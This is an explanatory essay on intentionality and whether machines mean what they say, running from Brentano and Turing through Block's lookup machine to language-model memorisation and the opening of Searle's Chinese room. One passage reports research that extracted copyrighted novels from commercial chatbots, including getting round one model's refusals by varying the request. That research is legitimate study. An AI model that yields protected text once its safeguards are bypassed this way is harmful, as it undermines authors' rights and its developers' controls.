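# The Chinese Room and the Tape Recorder: Whether a Machine Can Mean Anything by What It Says

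## What it is for words and thoughts to be about something

Whether a machine can mean anything by what it says is a question in the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of language. It concerns intentionality, philosophers' term for the property of being about something. A belief can be about the weather and a headline can be about an election, while the weather and the election are not about anything. The philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano brought the notion into modern philosophy in 1874. The question became a practical one in the twentieth century with the arrival of computers, which handle symbols, and symbols ordinarily stand for things. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed to count a machine as intelligent if it could pass for a human in typed conversation. Thirty years later the American philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined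 a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for characters he cannot read, and concluded that no program could by itself give a machine understanding. Philosophers have argued about that conclusion ever since, and the argument has concerned machines that people talk to every day since chatbots came into wide use in late 2022.

Here are four ways the sentence "The kettle is boiling" might turn up. A cook says it to a guest. A novelist puts it in a book. A tape recorder plays back the cook's voice the next morning, when the kettle is cold. Wind and tide, by an extremely unlikely accident, leave grooves in the sand that spell it.

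The cook's words are about the kettle on her stove. She can see the steam, believes that the water is boiling, and uses an English sentence to communicate that belief. Reference is the relation between her words "the kettle" and the object on the stove. The content of her remark is what would have to be so for it to be true, which is that the water in that kettle is boiling. In the novel, the words don't refer to a real kettle. They are about a kettle in a story, because a novelist wrote them as part of one and readers take them that way. The recorder is a less clear case than it looks. A listener who knows where the sounds came from can learn from them that a kettle was boiling yesterday, but nothing in the recorder keeps track of kettles, and it would play the same sounds in a house without one. An English reader could read the grooves in the sand, but there is no kettle that they are about.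 Since the words are the same in all four cases, the words alone don't determine what, if anything, they are about in a given case.

### Aboutness, intending and consciousness

Brentano defined mental phenomena as those that "contain an object intentionally within themselves". When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we love or desire, we love or desire something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, he also claimed that all mental phenomena and no physical phenomena have this feature, a thesis that shaped much of twentieth-century philosophy of mind. Tim Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, warns that analytical philosophers have often misread what Brentano meant by an object "in" the mind, but the later debate about machines needs only the plainer notion of being about something.

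Aboutness is an odd relation. Daniel Dennett and John Haugeland point out in *Intentionality* (1987) that nobody can sit next to a person who does not exist, but anybody can want a two-ton diamond even though there has never been one. Aboutness also depends on how one thinks of the object. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but someone who believes that Jones is harmless may not believe that the Mad Strangler is harmless. Brentano noticed that causation differs from aboutness because both the cause and the effect have to exist. A causal explanation of aboutness therefore has to include how a thought can be about something that never existed to cause it.

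The word "intentionality" comes from a Latin verb for aiming or pointing. It misleads English readers because it has no special connection to intending. A cook's intention to make tea is an intentional state, but so is her belief that the kettle is boiling, which involves no plan to do anything.

Intentionality is also distinct from consciousness. Searle counts beliefs, desires and intentions as intentional states but leaves out undirected anxiety and depression. A vague dread about nothing in particular is still conscious, and if such states exist, Brentano was wrong to say that everything mental has an object. The cook also still believes that fire heats water while she is in dreamless sleep. These examples leave open whether a creature could have one without ever having the other, and Searle came to hold that a genuinely intentional state must at least be capable of becoming conscious.

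### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

According to the usual explanation, given by Dennett and Haugeland, the written sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" is about Napoleon because it belongs to a language whose speakers have beliefs about him and want to communicate them. *Semantic engines* (Haugeland 1981) introduced the standard terms for the distinction between derived and original intentionality. Writing and smoke signals have derived, or derivative, intentionality, meaning that they are about something only because someone uses or interprets them that way. A state has original intentionality, which Searle calls "intrinsic", if it is about something without depending on anyone's interpretation or use. The cook's belief about her kettle is the standard sort of example, since it would be about the kettle even if nobody ever interpreted her.

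Derived intentionality is still real. A printed recipe is about eggs, and a reader who takes it to be about onions is mistaken. A state with original intentionality may have its origins in brain chemistry, evolution or childhood, so long as its aboutness does not depend on an interpreter. The main reason for thinking that some states must have original intentionality is a regress. If ink is about Napoleon because people use it with certain beliefs and purposes, those beliefs and purposes must already be about something. If their aboutness is also derived, it is hard to see where the chain could begin. Dennett nevertheless rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality, for human minds as well as for machines.

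In a thesis on Searle's notion of intentionality, Jafarov (2019) lists "as if" intentionality beside the intrinsic and derived kinds. Searle uses this third label for talk that he does not take literally, as when people say that an automatic door knows when to open or that a thermostat thinks the room is cold. He explains that tools are extensions of their users' purposes, so it comes naturally to describe them as we describe their users. In his view, such talk is a convenient metaphor for something that involves no intentionality, since in the thermostat a piece of metal simply bends and closes a circuit. The "20" on the thermostat's dial does have derived intentionality, because makers and users take it to stand for a temperature, but the thermostat's "opinion" of the room is only as-if.

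An encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things because people designed it for their own use. Suppose someone loaded its text into a computer and turned its index into a system that answers typed questions. Dennett and Haugeland observe that naive users might suppose they were communicating with somebody, but that most of us would say they were still using a tool. They call this a persuasive theme but "not really an argument". That seems right, because the example vividly illustrates that automating a book need not produce a thinker, but gives no reason to think that further changes to the machine couldn't produce one.

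### What words mean and what speakers mean

Suppose the guest has offered to make the tea. When the cook says that the kettle is boiling, she means that he should get up and make it, and he understands her, though the words themselves don't mean that. This is speaker meaning, and the British philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of it in his article *Meaning* (1957). On his account, a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends to produce a belief or some other response in her hearer, and intends the hearer to arrive at it at least partly by recognising that intention. The standing meaning of the words is what they mean in English, whoever says them. Speaker meaning differs from standing meaning in hints, irony and slips of the tongue.

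Grice contrasted these cases with natural signs. Smoke means fire, and steam at the spout means that the water is boiling, but nobody means anything by the steam. If there is no fire, then the smoke did not mean fire, and anyone who thought it did was mistaken. But a man who shouts "Fire!" when there is no fire still means that there is one, and what he means is false. A belief can likewise be false and still be about its object, so a theory of aboutness that allowed only for natural signs would leave out something essential. Some cases are mixed. A kettle's whistling is a natural effect of steam, but somebody fitted the whistle to call people to the stove.

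The grooves in the sand are a natural sign of wind and tide. They match an English sentence that has a standing meaning, but they have no speaker meaning. The recording had a speaker, the cook, and may have a second if a prankster plays the tape to fetch the guest in from the garden.

Grice hoped to explain the standing meaning of words by speaker meaning, that is, by what people regularly mean when they use them. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, Searle likewise grounds the derived intentionality of language in the more basic intentionality of the mind and brain. If they are right that linguistic meaning comes from minds, a sentence can get its standing meaning from a community of speakers, and whatever produces a copy of it need not supply any.

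### A pocket calculator

When someone presses 2, +, 2 and = on a pocket calculator, the display shows 4. The keys close circuits, and the chip changes patterns of high and low voltage according to fixed rules until certain segments of the display light up. The syntax of such a system is the shape and arrangement of its symbols. The rules depend only on syntax, so the circuit would work the same way if the keys were labelled with pictures of fruit. The system's semantics is what the symbols mean. For example, "4" stands for the number four and "+" for addition.

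Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings such as =5=1÷ and 71÷92×. Read in the ordinary way, they are gibberish. There are over a trillion ways to reassign the fifteen symbols among the familiar numerals and signs, and most of these also yield gibberish or falsehoods. But if "=" stands for one, "5" for plus, "1" for equals and "÷" for two, the first string reads 1 + 1 = 2. Under the full scheme, the second reads 9 = 27 ÷ 3, and the machine's other strings also come out true. Haugeland argues that such a reading is not arbitrary, because someone who has it can learn about numbers from the machine and can use what they know about numbers to predict what the machine will print. This is also why calculators are useful. If the designer starts the machine from truths and chooses rules that never lead from a truth to a falsehood, its answers will be true even if it only follows the shapes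 of the symbols.

The calculator may still mean nothing by "4". Searle says that a computer that types "4" in answer to "2 plus 2 equals?" has no idea that "4" means 4. Fred Dretske's theory of content is quite unlike Searle's, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he agreed with Searle that adding machines do not literally add, and that people add by using them.

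A program is the set of instructions that fixes which patterns follow which, and its implementation is a particular physical system running it. Dennett used this distinction to object to Searle's talk of a "program by itself", since a program lying on a shelf cannot cause even a simple addition. One program can have many implementations. Haugeland remarks that peg solitaire would be the same game if it were played with marbles instead of pegs, or with helicopters on a big enough board. In the same way, a clerk with pencil and paper could carry out the calculator's program.

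Functionalists apply this thought to the mind. They hold that a mental state is the state it is because of what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of, much as anything that holds a door open can be a doorstop. Similarly, when a column of digits adds up to ten or more, something has to record that one must be added to the next column, and whatever does so is the carry, whether it is a voltage or a cog in a calculator or a pencil mark on paper. A functionalist might say that the belief that the kettle is boiling is, roughly, the state that typically results from seeing steam or hearing the whistle and that, together with a desire for tea, sends a person to the stove. If a view like this is correct, a computer could in principle have beliefs. Behaving like a believer would not be enough, though, because functionalists also require the behaviour to have the right inner causes.

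### Language models, and two questions about them

A present-day language model is a program too, but nobody wrote rules into it for talking about kettles. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece (a word or part of one). Developers train it on an enormous body of text, using an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. To produce text, the system picks a likely piece, adds it to the end and repeats the process. In further training, people or other programs judge the model's answers, or software checks them, for instance by running code the model wrote, and the procedure adjusts the numbers to make well-rated answers more likely. Many models also take images, which software converts into lists of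 numbers that the network can process alongside the text. Developers also connect models to tools. When the model produces a request in a set format, another program searches the web or does a calculation and adds the result to the model's input as text.

In 1981 Haugeland distinguished two ways to argue that a symbol-handling machine could not have a mind. The first is that it will never even act as if it understood, and the second is that something would be missing however well it acted. He compared these to two complaints about a drink made from coal tar, that it could never taste like wine and that it would not be wine however it tasted. Haugeland expected the first argument to be more successful. Language models have made it much harder to defend, at least for conversation, and have left the second about as strong as it was.

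When a model prints "The kettle is boiling", whether the words mean anything is a separate question from whether the model means anything by them. The words have their standard English meaning, as they would in a book. Whether the model means anything by them depends on whether any of its states is about kettles independently of the people who built it and read its output, and, if Grice was right about speakers, on whether it has intentions towards its readers. Something can meet the first condition without the second, as a dog may well have beliefs about its dinner but mean nothing, in Grice's sense, by its bark. An answer can therefore be meaningful, fluent and true even if no speaker meant anything by it.

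Haugeland contrasted a book with a perfect robot. A book does not respond to its own contents, so readers credit the opinions in it to the author. The robot would act on its opinions, defend them and change them when it met counter-evidence, which would suggest that the opinions were its own. Whether they would be depends on what original intentionality requires. Philosophers have proposed causal links to the things represented, a function acquired through selection or learning, a role in inference, behaviour that can be predicted well by ascribing beliefs, the biology of brains (or something with the same causal powers), and conscious experience.

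## The tape recorder and the table of stored answers

A tape recorder that plays "I am hungry" is not hungry, and it isn't lying either. Almost nobody disputes this, but people disagree about why, and the reason determines which other machines also mean nothing by what they say. If the recorder means nothing because it is a machine, then no computer means anything. If it means nothing because it plays the same sounds whatever is happening around it, then a machine that responds to its surroundings might mean something.

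The objection that producing words is not the same as meaning them is older than computers and has no single founding text. The Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays found it in Descartes and Locke. In *Can Machines Think?* (1952), he recalled that both held we would hesitate to credit a parrot with conscious thought even if it talked and argued like a man. Mays thought the same of a machine that repeated "I feel toothache". He wrote that we might suppose there was a gramophone record inside.

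### A sonnet and a recording of a sonnet

Mays was joining a dispute that the neurosurgeon Jefferson (1949) had started with *The mind of mechanical man*, a lecture he gave in London that June. Jefferson said he would not call a machine the equal of a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, "not by the chance fall of symbols", and know that it had written it. He allowed that a machine could "artificially signal" pleasure or grief, but he called that an easy contrivance.

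Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replied that we already question people to find out whether they understand a thing or have learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined an oral examination of a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the machine objects that "a winter's day" means a typical one.

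Turing took Jefferson's "easy contrivance" to cover such devices as a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on from time to time. He doubted that Jefferson would apply the phrase to a machine that could keep up its side of the examination. Turing conceded the point about the recording, and thought its failing was that it could not go on to answer questions.

He also argued that anyone who still disagreed would be driven to solipsism, since on that view the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. Mays denied this, writing that we can have indirect knowledge of other minds and that Jefferson was making a causal claim about where poems come from. A sonnet and a good defence of it do not prove that feelings produced them, because relays or monkeys at typewriters might have.

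Mays is right that good answers do not entail any particular cause, but the monkeys are a weak example. Chance might produce one good answer, but it is extremely unlikely to produce a fifth when the examiner has chosen the fifth question based on the first four answers. Something in the machine must be keeping track of the questions. Turing's examination does not establish what that something is, or whether keeping track of the questions is enough for the machine to mean its answers.

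A different complaint about machines in the same years was that their words and results belonged to somebody else. Gonçalves's history of the controversy, *Can machines think?*, quotes the physicist Douglas Hartree, who wrote in 1949 that the designer and the operator do all the thinking beforehand. Hartree found the same idea in Ada Lovelace's remark a century earlier that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what we know how to order it to perform. Turing had already addressed this point in a February 1947 lecture. He agreed that people had so far given computers only jobs they had thought out in detail, but asked whether they must always use them that way. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience.

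These men argued mainly about thought, feeling and originality, not meaning. An exception is a remark by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi at a seminar in Manchester in October 1949, which Turing and Jefferson also attended. In the notes of the discussion, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Polanyi places the "Semantic Function" outside any system that can be formalised. The notes are brief, and the remark is more an assertion than an argument, but it is close to what Searle defended thirty years later.

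### Putnam on the phonograph record

By 1964 the comparison with a recording was a stock argument. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam, one of the founders of functionalism, called it the phonograph-record argument and put it on a list of bad ones. As Putnam states it in *Robots* (1964), the argument is that a robot only "plays" behaviour the way a record plays music, and that when we laugh at a robot's joke, we are enjoying the programmer's wit.

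Putnam asked whether a robot he named Oscar is conscious. By "conscious" he meant having feelings, thoughts, attitudes and character traits, so his question includes whether Oscar means anything by his words. Oscar is made of different parts from a human being but has the same psychology, which means that his states are related to one another, to what he senses and to what he does in the same ways as a human's. This is a stronger condition than behaving alike. Putnam points out that two people can obey the same psychological laws and behave quite differently.

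Putnam names nobody as the author of the phonograph argument. Some pages later, he discusses a different argument that he had heard in conversation from Paul Ziff, whose short article *The Feelings of Robots* (1959) had provoked several replies. In the article, Ziff held that only living things can literally have feelings, and that robots are mechanisms, which can break down but cannot die. In the version Putnam reports, something in the garden looks and grows like a flower but turns out to have gears and tiny furnaces inside. We would call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. On this argument, structure rather than behaviour determines whether a thing is alive, and what is not alive cannot be conscious.

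The difference matters because a robot that learned, improvised and surprised its makers would escape the phonograph argument but not Ziff's. Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, similarly argues that Ziff's argument does not depend on any specific technology. J. J. C. Smart answered Ziff in the same year, disputing that the distinction between mechanisms and living things could support Ziff's conclusion. A machine that repaired and reproduced itself would be hard to place on either side. Putnam imagined engineers building two artefacts with the same psychology and purpose, one out of soft, protoplasm-like stuff and the other out of hardware. On Ziff's view, the meaning of the word "alive" may oblige us to call the soft one conscious and the hard one not. Putnam thought that most English speakers would find this dogmatic. He concluded that "Oscar is alive" may be false but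 is not a contradiction.

Putnam's main reply to the phonograph argument was that it leaves out robots that learn. He imagines a robot that starts out as helpless as a newborn baby and picks up our culture by growing up among people. One day it makes up a joke. Its programmer never thought of the joke and could not have predicted it, any more than a psychologist who knew all the laws of human psychology could predict what her friends will say at dinner. The joke is not the programmer's, because the programmer only invented "a system which could one day produce new jokes".

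That refutes the claim that a robot's wit must always be its programmer's, but it does not show that the wit is the robot's. A machine that drew words at random from a dictionary would eventually print a funny sentence that nobody had thought of, and the sentence would have no author, like the grooves that wind and tide left in the sand. Putnam's robot has a much stronger claim to its joke than the random machine, because it learned what people find funny. That claim rests on how the joke arose, and the joke's being new to the programmer does not strengthen it. Present language models fit Putnam's description at least in that their developers did not write their sentences and often cannot predict them. A critic who wants to find a human author must therefore look elsewhere, perhaps among the people who wrote the training text.

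Putnam also replied more generally that the phonograph argument relies on only two facts about robots, that somebody made them and that they are deterministic systems whose behaviour the maker selected in advance. As far as we know, neither is true of us, but that is contingent. We might one day discover that superintelligent creators made us and anticipated our every utterance. If the argument were sound, that discovery would show that we are not conscious.

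This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the recorder's words lack meaning because they were designed or predictable. If a woman learned tonight that she had been built in a workshop, her past complaints of hunger would still have been complaints. But the reply does not show that the recorder means anything, and a defender of the objection can restate it without mentioning design. Putnam's superintelligent creators would have foreseen what people would say, but those people would still have picked their words for reasons, whereas a tape recorder only plays back stored sounds. On this restatement, whether words have meaning depends on how the speaker or machine produces them now, not on whether its maker foresaw them.

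Putnam thought the arguments on the other side were no better, and concluded that whether Oscar is conscious calls for a decision, not a discovery. (He preferred to decide in Oscar's favour, since he thought discriminating by the hardness of body parts was as silly as discriminating by skin colour.) His conclusion goes further than his evidence. Bad arguments on both sides may mean that there is no fact of the matter, but they may also mean that nobody has found a good argument yet.

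### The parrot and the photocell

If being designed is not what prevents the recorder from meaning what it plays, at least three other things might. First, it is insensitive to its circumstances, and will play "I am hungry" whether or not anyone is hungry or listening. Second, its output is not connected to other claims, since nothing in the machine serves as a reason for "I am hungry" or follows from it, and no later event will cause it to withdraw the claim. Third, someone else chose the words, for their own purposes or for none. An engineer can build a machine that lacks only some of these features, so we can ask how much each one matters.

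The American philosopher Robert Brandom, notably in *Articulating Reasons* (2000), has used the example of a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" when it sees something red. A photocell with a red filter, wired to a tape of the same words, responds in the same way. Both are sensitive to the occasion, so their noise is what Grice would call a natural sign of red things, and a blind man could use either of them to sort tomatoes. But the photocell is not telling him that the tomato is red, so the tape recorder must lack something more than sensitivity to the occasion.

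Brandom thinks it is not, because the noise has no links to other claims. The parrot does not treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", as implying "That's coloured" or as ruling out "That's green", whereas a child who has the concept does. On Brandom's view, making a claim means taking a position that one can be asked to defend and that commits one to other positions. He therefore holds that a response that can neither serve as a reason nor be supported by one is not a claim, however reliably it is produced.

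When a red lamp lights a white wall, the photocell plays "That's red". It is working properly, since it responds to red light exactly as its builder intended. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, which are mechanical or electrical faults, from errors of conclusion, such as typing a false sentence, and observed that the second kind can arise only when some meaning is attached to the output. He saw no reason to deny that machines can make errors of conclusion. In the photocell's case, though, the listener attaches the meaning, and nothing in the device counts as a mistake about the wall.

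Putnam's robots have a better claim than the photocell to mean what they say. When one of them finds out that a thing it called red was not red, it says "well, it looked red", and from then on it distinguishes how things look from how they are. Suppose that when something looks red to a robot, the state it is in is that a switch, flip-flop 72, is on. The robot can report "It looks red" whenever it is in that state, and it neither needs nor can give a reason. It can properly say "Flip-flop 72 is on" only if it has worked this out from theory and observation. The same physical state makes both sentences true, but different rules govern their use, and Putnam takes the meaning of an utterance to depend on such rules. In the photocell, one state triggers one noise, and there are no further rules for it to follow or break.

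Brandom may be asking for too much. A toddler who calls tomatoes and fire engines red seems to be saying something about them even if she can't yet tell anyone that red things are coloured, and a dog can have beliefs about its dinner without being able to defend them. One answer is that links come in degrees and the toddler has a few. Another is that Brandom has described what it takes to make a claim, and that a state can be about something without being a claim. Philosophers who explain content by causes or biological function give the second answer. On their view, the photocell's problem, if it has one, is not a lack of links.

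Authorship depends partly on links. A speaker can be the author of what she says without having invented the words or even the sentence. People who call a tomato red didn't invent the word "red". Someone who murmurs "Alas, poor Yorick" over a burnt casserole is quoting, but the joke is hers because she picked the line for a reason and could explain it. The parrot has no reason of its own for producing its words when it does. A singer who has learned an aria by ear in a language she doesn't know is an intermediate case. She means to sing it, and may mean to move her audience, but she does not mean what the words mean.

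Suppose an engineer tries to give the photocell its missing links. She adds a microphone and a second tape, which plays "Yes" when someone asks "Is it coloured?" A third tape plays "No" in reply to "Is it green?", and a fourth plays a retraction of "That's red" if someone mentions the lamp. Each addition fills one gap by storing one more answer. With enough tapes the device would give all the right answers, yet it's hard to believe that any single tape turns it into something that means what it plays.

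### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block took this to its limit. He imagines a typed conversation with a time limit, say an hour. Only so many characters will fit into an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A very large team of clever people goes through them and records on tape every one in which the machine's half is sensible. The machine does nothing but look up its replies on this tape. When the judge types a sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types out its second line. When the judge types again, it searches for those that begin with the three lines so far, picks one and types out its fourth.

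The machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge might type, so if intelligence were simply the capacity to respond sensibly in conversation, the machine would be intelligent. But it only looks up its replies, and Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. Any intelligence the replies show belongs to the people who compiled the list. Block concluded that intelligence is not just a capacity to behave in certain ways, but also depends on the processing that produces the behaviour. Two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in their processing so that only one is intelligent. Block called this doctrine psychologism.

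The argument depends on the judgement that the machine is not intelligent, which a determined behaviourist can reject. But that judgement is hard to reject once one sees how little goes on inside the machine. Suppose the judge invents a card game, explains the rules and proposes a round. The machine will play correctly and improve with practice, because some of its stored conversations show a sensible person learning that game. Putnam had answered the phonograph argument by saying that robots can learn, and during the hour of the test Block's machine behaves exactly as if it were learning. Putnam had anticipated something like this machine. He wrote that a robot whose brain was only a library of predetermined routines "would indeed be uninteresting", and he thought it could never learn anything its programmer did not know. If the library were big enough, an observer could not detect that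 inability from the robot's behaviour.

The machine's output shows all the links between claims, but its workings contain none of them. The entries on the tape were only ever connected in the minds of the people who compiled them. The machine will agree that scarlet things are red, give reasons and withdraw a remark that the judge has refuted. But if someone erased the stretch of tape on which it tells one judge that tomatoes are red, every other conversation about tomatoes and redness would stay the same, because no entry depends on any other. A person who stopped believing that tomatoes are red would change her answers to a great many questions at once.

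The machine also responds only to the conversation so far. If the judge asks what time it is or whether it is raining, it must evade the question or guess. This limitation bears on a reply to Block. *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes, which would leave a behaviourist view of intelligence intact. The reply has some force, because an hour of typing is a narrow sample of what a speaker can do with words. But Block's builders could add a clock and a camera, and list a sensible reply for every combination of time, picture and conversation. Although the table would be far larger, the machine would still only look up stored answers. The objection therefore counts more against the version of the machine that only reads typed remarks than against the idea behind it.

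Block was writing about intelligence, but the case is if anything clearer for meaning. The sentence "I am hungry" on the tape already has a meaning in English, and the person who wrote it down was composing a line for an imaginary speaker, as a novelist does. The machine only looks the sentence up. If this verdict is right, good conversation, however long and flexible, does not guarantee that the other party means anything, but we still don't know what sort of processing would have been enough.

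### The size of the table

No one could build Block's machine. In *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (2009), the Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque used addition to make this point against Searle's man in the room. His example is adding twenty ten-digit numbers. Each number has 10^10 possibilities, so there are (10^10)^20 = 10^200 different lists, and a book of answers would need an entry for each. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Instructions for adding a column of figures, however, fit on a page. So anything that reliably gives the right total for lists chosen by a stranger is not looking up the answers in a complete table.

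Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates how large a table of stored replies would have to be to hold a conversation. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible strings of 100 words. A table that stored one 100-word reply to each, at about 1,300 bits a reply, would take up roughly 10^403 bits. Under Choi's definition, a system memorises if its description has to grow with the number of answers it can give, and it knows a domain if a description of fixed length yields correct answers without limit. For example, a multiplication table gets longer with every problem it covers, while a procedure for long multiplication stays the same length.

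The definition separates storing answers from working them out, but it has an odd consequence, which Choi accepts. An adding circuit built for numbers of a certain width does not "know" addition, because wider numbers need more circuitry, while a short program for the same sums does. More importantly, the definition does not address whether a system that works out its answers means anything by them. A program for long multiplication counts as knowing, but its length does not settle the original dispute over whether it means the number four by "4". Choi holds that meaning, in any domain where correct answers can be specified, consists in arranging operations so that the answers come out correct, but anyone who doubts that a calculator means anything will doubt this too.

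Block could grant all these figures. He claimed only that his machine is possible in principle, and if it is, then behaving like an intelligent being is different from being one. But the figures do affect what we may infer from a conversation in the actual world. Nothing in the actual world could answer freely chosen questions well for an hour by using a complete table, so Turing's examination is better evidence than Block's argument might suggest. In Agência FAPESP's *Study discusses the relevance of the Turing Test in today's world*, Gonçalves credits the computer scientist Stuart Shieber with showing that the memory needed for all possible conversations would exceed the known universe. Gonçalves takes this to suggest that today's AI systems have some level of generalisation and reasoning. Generalisation of some kind does follow, if the systems really do cope with unfamiliar questions.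 Reasoning needs separate evidence, because a system can go beyond its stored examples in cruder ways, such as filling the gaps in a familiar pattern.

### What a language model can and cannot have by heart

The same arithmetic applies to language models. A model handles text in pieces called tokens, and a typical vocabulary has about 100,000 of them. A prompt of 100 tokens, a paragraph of perhaps 75 words, can take (10^5)^100 = 10^500 forms. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each step, there would still be 10^100 sensible prompts. The largest models have perhaps 10^12 adjustable numbers, or parameters. That is too few to hold a separate entry for each of 10^100 prompts under any storage scheme, so a language model is not Block's machine.

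A more modest possibility remains, that a language model stores a great many answers and produces the rest in some other way. A student who has memorized twenty essays can do very well in an exam that repeats its questions every year. The arithmetic doesn't rule out a language model doing the same, since it can store far more than twenty essays.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much training data language models store. A model may predict a sentence well because it has stored that sentence or because it has learned how English works. To rule out the second possibility, they trained models on sequences of random tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so any success at prediction had to come from storage. As they enlarged the training set, the total amount a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.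 When they trained models on ordinary text instead, the models stored individual items until they reached that capacity. After that, the amount stored about particular items fell, and the models began to do better on text they had not seen.

If the figure held for a model with 10^12 parameters, far larger than any they tested, its capacity would be 3.6 × 10^12 bits, or about 450 gigabytes. A novel of half a million characters compresses to around a million bits, so a model that used all its capacity to store novels could hold over three million of them. That is still a vanishingly small fraction of what Block's table would contain.

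Real models have memorised some books, at least in part. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) studied models whose parameters anyone can download, so they could compute the probability of a passage directly instead of waiting for a model to produce it. They divided each book into overlapping stretches of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each stretch and calculated how likely it was to continue with exactly the next 50. For Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, the probability was at least one half for passages covering 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. A model must give each correct token a probability of nearly 99 per cent on average to have an even chance of producing all 50, and general familiarity with children's fiction could not explain that. But even the largest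 models had not memorised most of the books tested, in whole or in part.

The unevenness is not surprising. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits for each of its 70 billion parameters, it can store only about a sixtieth of a bit per token, so it could have memorized only a small fraction of its training text. Text that appears on the internet in thousands of copies and quotations is the most likely to be memorized.

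Commercial chatbots, whose developers train them not to reproduce books, can do the same. For *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four systems from 2025 the opening of a book, asked them to continue and then kept asking for more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 per cent, but only after the researchers got round its safeguards by trying many altered versions of the request. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped at 4 per cent. These figures are a lower limit on what each model had stored, since a model that refused one prompt might have reproduced more in response to another.

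A model that recites a chapter of Harry Potter on request is doing roughly what a tape recorder does, and no one would look to the model to learn what the sentences were written to convey. But recitation and composition look alike on the page. When a model produces a correct proof or a graceful paragraph about grief, it may have memorized the text, lightly adapted it, or written something new, and readers cannot tell which from its quality. Changing the question helps, as it helped Turing's examiner, because a model that has only stored the solution to a puzzle will tend to repeat it even after someone changes the puzzle so that the solution is wrong.

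Passing that test would show that a model was not reciting stored answers, but not that it meant what it printed. A pocket calculator also works out its sums instead of looking them up, and it doesn't mean anything by the results.

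## The man in the Chinese room

Searle's 1980 argument was meant to apply to every program that anyone could write, however cleverly it worked out its answers, and not just to easy targets such as a pocket calculator or a machine that looks up its replies. His main example was a program that the AI researcher Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had developed to answer questions about short stories.

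### The hamburger story

In one of the stories, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Anyone who hears this will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, though the story doesn't include that detail. In another version, he is very pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, and people will say that he ate it. Schank's program could give the same answers by using a "script", a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants, to fill in what a story left out.

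Schank wrote in 1978 that the program, called SAM, "understands stories" about subjects it had knowledge of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant that SAM could build a chain of causes and effects representing what happened in the story. That is a modest, technical sense of the word. By 2015, Schank held that no computer understands what people tell it.

Searle argued against a bolder claim, which he named strong AI. It holds that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. On this view, the program understands the story and also explains how people understand it. Searle noted that Schank might not believe this himself. Searle did not object to what he called weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

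Searle proposed testing a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if your own mind worked the way the theory describes. He knew no Chinese, and doubted he could even tell Chinese writing from Japanese. So he imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese characters. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first. Finally they pass in a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which characters to hand back. He can follow these rules by looking only at the shapes of the characters. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the English rules the program, and they call the characters he hands back answers to the questions.

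After a while he becomes so good at this, and the programmers so good at writing rules, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker. The same people also give him stories and questions in English, and from the outside his answers in the two languages are equally good. But when he reads about the burned hamburger in English, he knows that the story is about a hamburger and works out that an angry customer probably didn't eat it, whereas in Chinese he only matches one symbol with another.

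The English stories make the case much stronger because they allow a comparison within one person, who has the same brain and education for both languages and performs equally well in each, yet understands only one. Searle granted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood French less well than English and German less well than French, but he understood no Chinese at all, and he thought the same was true of the computer.

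Before Searle, others had imagined people doing a computer's work. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program that a person could carry out by hand without knowing how to play chess. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass numbers to their neighbours for four hours, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. Searle's version has the advantage that a single person carries out the whole program and can tell us whether he understands the result.

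### Any program at all

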